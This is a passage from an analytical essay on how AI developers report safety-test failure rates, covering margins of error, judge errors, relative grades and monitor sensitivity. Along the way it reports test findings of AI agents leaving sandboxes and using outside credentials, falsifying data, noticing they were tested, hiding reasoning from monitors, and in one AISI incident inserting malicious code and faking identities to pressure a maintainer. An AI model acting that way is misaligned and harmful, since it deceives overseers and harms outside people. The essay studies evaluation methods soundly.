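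When a developer runs the evaluation, it already has the information for the basic fields but not the attack's success rates, which require tests on other models. Kaur says the developer already has all the information, but concedes elsewhere in the paper that the success rate against acceptable models is especially hard to measure.

The template also has no field for the judge or its error rates, although these can change a low failure rate severalfold. It uses the same symbol, $m$, for the number of responses per prompt and for the size of a family of related outputs in the design effect. For Anthropic's 328 Claude 2 prompts, with five responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the template's formula would give an effective sample of 109. The correct figure, calculated from all 1,640 responses, is 547.

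### Comparisons with the previous model

A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model at release. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, for Claude Opus 4.1 on policy-violating requests. The rate covers single responses to single requests, in English only. It averages the rates for standard thinking (98.45%) and extended thinking (99.06%).

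The overall margin is what results from treating the two modes as independent samples. If both modes received the same prompts, an unrepresentative choice of prompts would affect both, and the margin would be too narrow for a claim about other requests.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the corresponding result in words. The harmless response rate was slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its results on election integrity were slightly lower but within the margin of error.

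A difference within the margin of error could reflect no change or a real decline, and small declines can add up unnoticed when developers compare each model only with the one before. Anthropic described Opus 5 as performing comparably to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 as broadly comparable to Opus 5. If ten successive releases each lowered the harmless response rate by 0.3 points, every decline might fall within the margin of error, but a rate that started at 99% would end at 96%, with four times as many failures. Developers can check for this by also comparing each new model with a fixed older one.

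Some statements give no rate. Anthropic says it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" for Opus 5.5. The strength of that statement depends on how many people searched, for how long and with what skill. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, but a model can rank first and still fail often.

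Anthropic states its overall judgement of risk in words, not as a measured rate. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Converting percentages to counts can also change how a comparison looks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. For 1,800 scenarios, that is about 56, 378 and 59 cases. The improvement over Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be due to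 chance, but the difference of about three cases from Opus 5.5 is no evidence that either model is safer.

### The same property in different tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results in several units. The next table lists five of these results. The first two concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What the figure counts | Result |
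|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt injections | Queries on which the model resisted | 99.79% |
| Gray Swan's prompt injections | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over behaviours | 8.5% |
| Replayed coding tasks | Tasks with a flag for serious misbehaviour | 34 of 54,218 (0.063%) |
| Apollo Research's labelling task | Runs in which the model falsified data | 17 of 10,000 (0.17%) |
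| UK AI Security Institute's hacking task | Simulated runs with attacks outside the permitted scope | 60 of 499 (12%) |

The first two results are compatible. If each of 15 independent attempts succeeded 0.21% of the time, at least one of the 15 would succeed 3% of the time. Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them, also used a different, curated set of attacks.

OpenAI warns that many of its test sets don't represent ordinary use. Its existing models had nearly reached the maximum score on an older safety benchmark, so it built its main one from conversations where those models were not yet giving ideal responses. This keeps the test informative but can exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of requests, but on different ones. On a test made only of the older model's failures, the older model would have a failure rate of 100% and the newer model a rate close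 to zero. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in a jailbreak test, where it expected earlier models to score low because the prompts were designed to defeat them. To check whether Astra's gains extended beyond familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training.

Results also depend on which situations a test includes. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment. Attacking that target counted as cheating. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary, since the test covered only two planted services. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI extended this warning to its alignment tests in general.

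The government testers' result in the last row of the table shows that the warning was needed. Their simulated task was also a difficult hacking problem, but it had internet access that seemed to be enabled by accident. Astra went outside its permitted scope in 12% of runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A reader who saw only the zero would have a very different view of the model from one who saw only the 12%.

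Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found 17 failures in 10,000 runs of one task. This gives a precise estimate of the failure rate, with a 95% interval from 0.10% to 0.27%, but only for that task. Apollo found no failures in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause. It considers these low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned.

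### Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks

OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees to estimate how often Astra would misbehave in real work. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn, while a language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission.

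Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Neither received a flag at level 4, but by the rule of three, the true rate of level 4 outputs could still be up to about one in 18,000, even if the monitor is perfect.

OpenAI describes the overall prevalence of this behaviour as very low, which fits one serious flag in about 1,600 tasks. But the monitor also flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks, or about 7,400, for lesser misbehaviour at level 1 or 2, such as overstating confidence in a result. The models rewrote only the last turn of each task, so the chance of a serious action somewhere in a whole task could be higher.

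The comparison depends on the monitor recognising both models' misbehaviour equally well. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than earlier models' to contain incriminating information. As a hypothetical example, if the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious actions but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 85, and most of the improvement would disappear. However, OpenAI's evidence of reduced visibility comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also expects many highly destructive actions to be recognisable without the chain of thought.

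OpenAI also tested how realistic the replays were. A judge that had to choose between the real and the simulated version of a task picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. After OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

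### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

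| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions per 100 runs | 15.6 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 of 122 (8.2%) |
| Runs of Mythos 5 with at least one | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with at least one | 1 of 35 (2.9%) |
| Runs of the other five models with at least one | 0 of 44 |
| Models with at least one | 2 of 7 |

AISI writes that the overwhelming majority of runs proceeded as intended. The share was 92% across all six models and 79% for Mythos 5. More runs of Mythos 5 would probably have raised the pooled failure rate. The other five models had no failures in 44 runs, which is compatible with an average failure rate of up to 6.6%.

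Even these bounds assume independent runs. AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most were part of one sustained effort by one agent. AISI also reports that an agent had left messages and instructions on a public website, which later agents found and used. One run could therefore make failures in later runs more likely, which would make an ordinary confidence interval for Mythos 5's 21% too narrow.

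None of the counts reflects severity. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI concludes that the behaviour was possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is in other conditions.

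### Grades relative to a reference model

Benchmark organisers sometimes replace the rate with a grade. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024, with five grades and 12 hazard categories. Four of the grades compare a model's share of unsafe responses with that of a reference system built from small open-weight models, while the top grade has an absolute limit. The last column assumes a reference system that gives unsafe responses 2% of the time.

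| Grade | Definition | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very good | Less than half | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as the reference system, however often that system fails. Unlike a raw rate, a relative grade is unaffected if the judge misses the same share of failures for both systems, because the ratio between their rates stays the same. But false alarms push the ratio towards 1. A model that fails 1% of the time is four times as safe as a reference that fails 4% of the time, and should be graded "Very good". If the judge catches every failure but also flags 2% of safe responses, it will flag about 3.0% of the model's responses and 5.9% of the reference's, and the model will be graded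 only "Good".

MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard as well as an overall grade, because a model can do well overall and still fail often on one hazard. Suppose the reference fails 2% of the time on each of 12 hazards, and a model fails 12% of the time on one and 1% on the other 11. The model's average is 1.9%, which earns a "Good", but its grade on the first hazard is "Poor". The top grade is also harder to establish for a single hazard. A thousand responses without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, three times the limit for "Excellent".

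### Rates from real traffic

Developers can avoid the problem of unrepresentative prompts by measuring real use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The company claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

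Both figures count what users wrote, not how often ChatGPT responded badly, so neither is a failure rate. OpenAI's failure rates on test conversations don't show how often ChatGPT responds badly in general use, because the company chose those conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI also gave rates per message, including 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent. That figure covers implicit as well as explicit indicators, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 0.15% of users.

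If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, its false alarms alone would exceed the reported 0.07%. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could change its figures significantly.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, give the user values that aren't their own, or lead the user to act in ways they might regret. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, or roughly 1,150 conversations. Severe potential for distorted actions appeared in about one in 6,000, or 250 conversations.

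These numbers are large enough to make sampling error small. But the study measures potential for harm and can't show what happened to the users afterwards. It assesses each conversation separately, so it could miss a gradual change over months in which every conversation seems harmless.

The number of requests a safety filter blocks is hard to interpret on its own. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Anthropic's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The drop could mean that the filters blocked fewer harmless requests, received fewer dangerous ones or missed more dangerous ones. Anthropic's claim that the filters are as robust as before needs separate evidence, such as a test with requests known to be dangerous.

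### Why developers report rates, and what critics reply

Rates make models comparable, but mostly only when a developer tests them together. OpenAI replayed identical tasks because real traffic differs between models in ways that would distort the comparison. It also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its graders, policies and test sets change.

Outputs may come from real conversations, so privacy is a reason not to publish them, but it is a weaker reason to withhold counts. Readers learn nothing about any employee from OpenAI's "34 of 54,218". Checking the judge is harder because someone has to read the conversations. Kaur recommends independent evaluators and protected test sets that outside bodies maintain. Evaluators with confidential access could also check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

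Developers can also point out that running more trials and having people label the outputs is expensive. Kaur replies that publishing an exact bound costs nothing, because the developer already has the numbers. Kaur is right about the number of trials and failures, but estimating a judge's sensitivity to rare failures can require many new labels.

Other critics focus on the step from a result to a decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model passes every test for a property, the developer should either presume that it has the property or admit that better tests were needed. For rare failures, the developer can also accept the tests as sound and claim only the upper bound on the failure rate that they support.

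His later criticism in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, written as thezvi, is harder to answer. He accepts most of Anthropic's decisions about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, including the one on biological weapons, but objects that readers can't tell what higher score would have changed that decision. Kaur proposes that developers register their decision criteria before testing, which would meet this objection without requiring extra outputs or labels.
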